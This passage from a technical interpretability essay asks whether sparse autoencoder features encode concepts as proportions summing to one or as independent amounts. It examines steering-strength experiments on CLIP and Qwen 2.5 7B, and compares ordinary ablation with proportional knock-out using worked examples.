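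Because the entries of each belief sum to one, this intervention specifies every increase and decrease. It changes the belief about one agent and leaves the belief about the other unchanged, which is also how steering within a group should work. The result is convincing evidence that these networks use the representation, but their training data were designed to have hidden states with probabilities, so it doesn't show that "formal" or "rabbit" works the same way in a large model.

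Ehrlich and colleagues also tried partial replacements, which produced intermediate predictions. Intermediate predictions alone don't distinguish shares from amounts, but their exact values could. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 percent under the original belief and 99 percent under the substituted one. If the network treats the mixed belief as probabilities, replacing one quarter of the original should give 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 99 = 25.5 percent. If the replacement instead moves the token's log-odds a quarter of the way from the original value to the substituted one, the result is about 9 percent. Researchers would have to make the change before the last layer, because the final scores are a linear function of that layer's output, apart from normalization.

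### Experiments that vary the strength

One successful method fits amounts more naturally than shares. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, multiplied all the active entries of an SAE for CLIP's image embeddings by the same factor. If the entries were shares, dividing by their new total would undo the change. In an ordinary SAE, apart from a term for the reconstruction error, it moves the embedding to

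x + a(x − b) = (1 + a)x − ab,

where b is the decoder offset, which is close to the average embedding, and a is the steering strength. The method therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from the average. Chatzoudis and colleagues then restored the embedding's original length, so only its direction changed.

Across three image datasets and two versions of CLIP, this raised classification accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. The weights 1 + a and −a sum to one, but the second is negative, so the embedding can leave the convex hull of the data. The improvement suggests that leaving the hull is not always harmful, but it is only weak evidence about steering inside a network, because CLIP compares the final embedding directly with text and has no later layers for an unusual embedding to disrupt.

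Other experiments that seem relevant to saturation don't distinguish shares from amounts. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that steering stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, as they increased the number of SAE features from 100 to 1,500. They varied the number of features, not the strength of one, although the result resembles the predicted maximum. They attribute it to lower-ranked features having little effect or a harmful one, but some sets that included randomly chosen lower-ranked features did better than the highest-ranked features alone.

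Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, varied the strength of an intervention meant to correct a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that had missed 79 of 144 medical emergencies. In one test, they clamped 20 SAE entries associated with emergencies, fixing them at either the average value from correctly detected emergencies or twice that value. Neither setting changed any answers, and neither did clamping random entries. The SAE had about 1,455 active entries per token, so 20 may have been too few to matter. Because the intervention had no measurable effect, this test can't show whether the effect has a maximum.

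Basu and colleagues also added a steering vector of length one, multiplied by strengths from 0.5 to 10. At a strength of 1, it corrected five missed emergencies and made five correct answers wrong. At 10, it corrected 19 and made four wrong. They saw no sign of overshoot at 10, the highest strength they tested. This result fits both accounts, because we would expect it if the model stores amounts, but an archetype could also lie farther out than the steering reached.

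A better test would compare related and unrelated concepts. Normalization can shrink every other concept whenever a researcher adds one. But if "hot" and "warm" share a fixed total, adding "hot" should weaken "warm" more than it weakens an unrelated concept such as "French". The researcher would need to measure each concept with a separate question, because "hot" and "warm" also compete as possible next words.

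### Removing a share

Ablation removes a concept to find out what it contributes. If the code (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) consists of amounts, setting the third entry to zero gives (0.5, 0.3, 0), and nothing else has to change. If the entries are shares, the missing 0.2 has to go somewhere. The earlier score, 4z_2 + 2z_3, again shows how much this matters:

| What happens to the 0.2 | New code | Change in score |
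|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it (amounts) | (0.5, 0.3, 0) | −0.4 |
| The others grow in proportion | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | −0.1 |
| The first concept takes it | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | −0.4 |
| The second concept takes it | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | +0.4 |

The third concept has a positive coefficient, but removing it can raise the score if a more influential concept takes its place. The first and third rows agree only because the first concept has no effect on the score.

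Lundborg and Pfister call the proportional version a knock-out. They also define a more general operation that transfers the weight of one set of parts to another, keeps the ratios within the receiving set, and leaves all other parts unchanged. A researcher can use it to test, for example, what happens when other colours replace "brown". If the colours form a group that sums to one, removing "brown" without a replacement would leave a patch with no colour, which the network may never have encountered. Adding a slack atom to the group would make "no colour" a valid state, and ablation would then work as it does for amounts.

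Ablating an amount and knocking out a share produce activations in the same direction, because the knock-out gives

(x − z_i d_i)/(1 − z_i).

The numerator is the activation after ordinary ablation, and dividing by 1 − z_i only makes it longer, by a factor of 1.25 in the example. For a share of 0.01, the factor is about 1.01, so dividing hardly matters. For a share of 0.9, the factor is 10, and two other concepts with shares of 0.06 and 0.04 grow to 0.6 and 0.4. Normalization removes this difference in length before the next layer, but it also enlarges what ordinary ablation leaves. With or without the division, the next layer therefore receives a strong mixture of two concepts that were barely present before.

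If the concept has a share of one, the formula divides by zero, because there are no other concepts to rescale. The researcher then has to choose a replacement, such as the average activation or another atom, and the measured effect depends on that choice.

To summarize the effect over a dataset, Lundborg and Pfister average only over the cases that the knock-out changes. This matters for sparse codes because if an atom is active on 1 percent of tokens, averaging over all tokens makes its effect look 100 times smaller than it is where the concept occurs.
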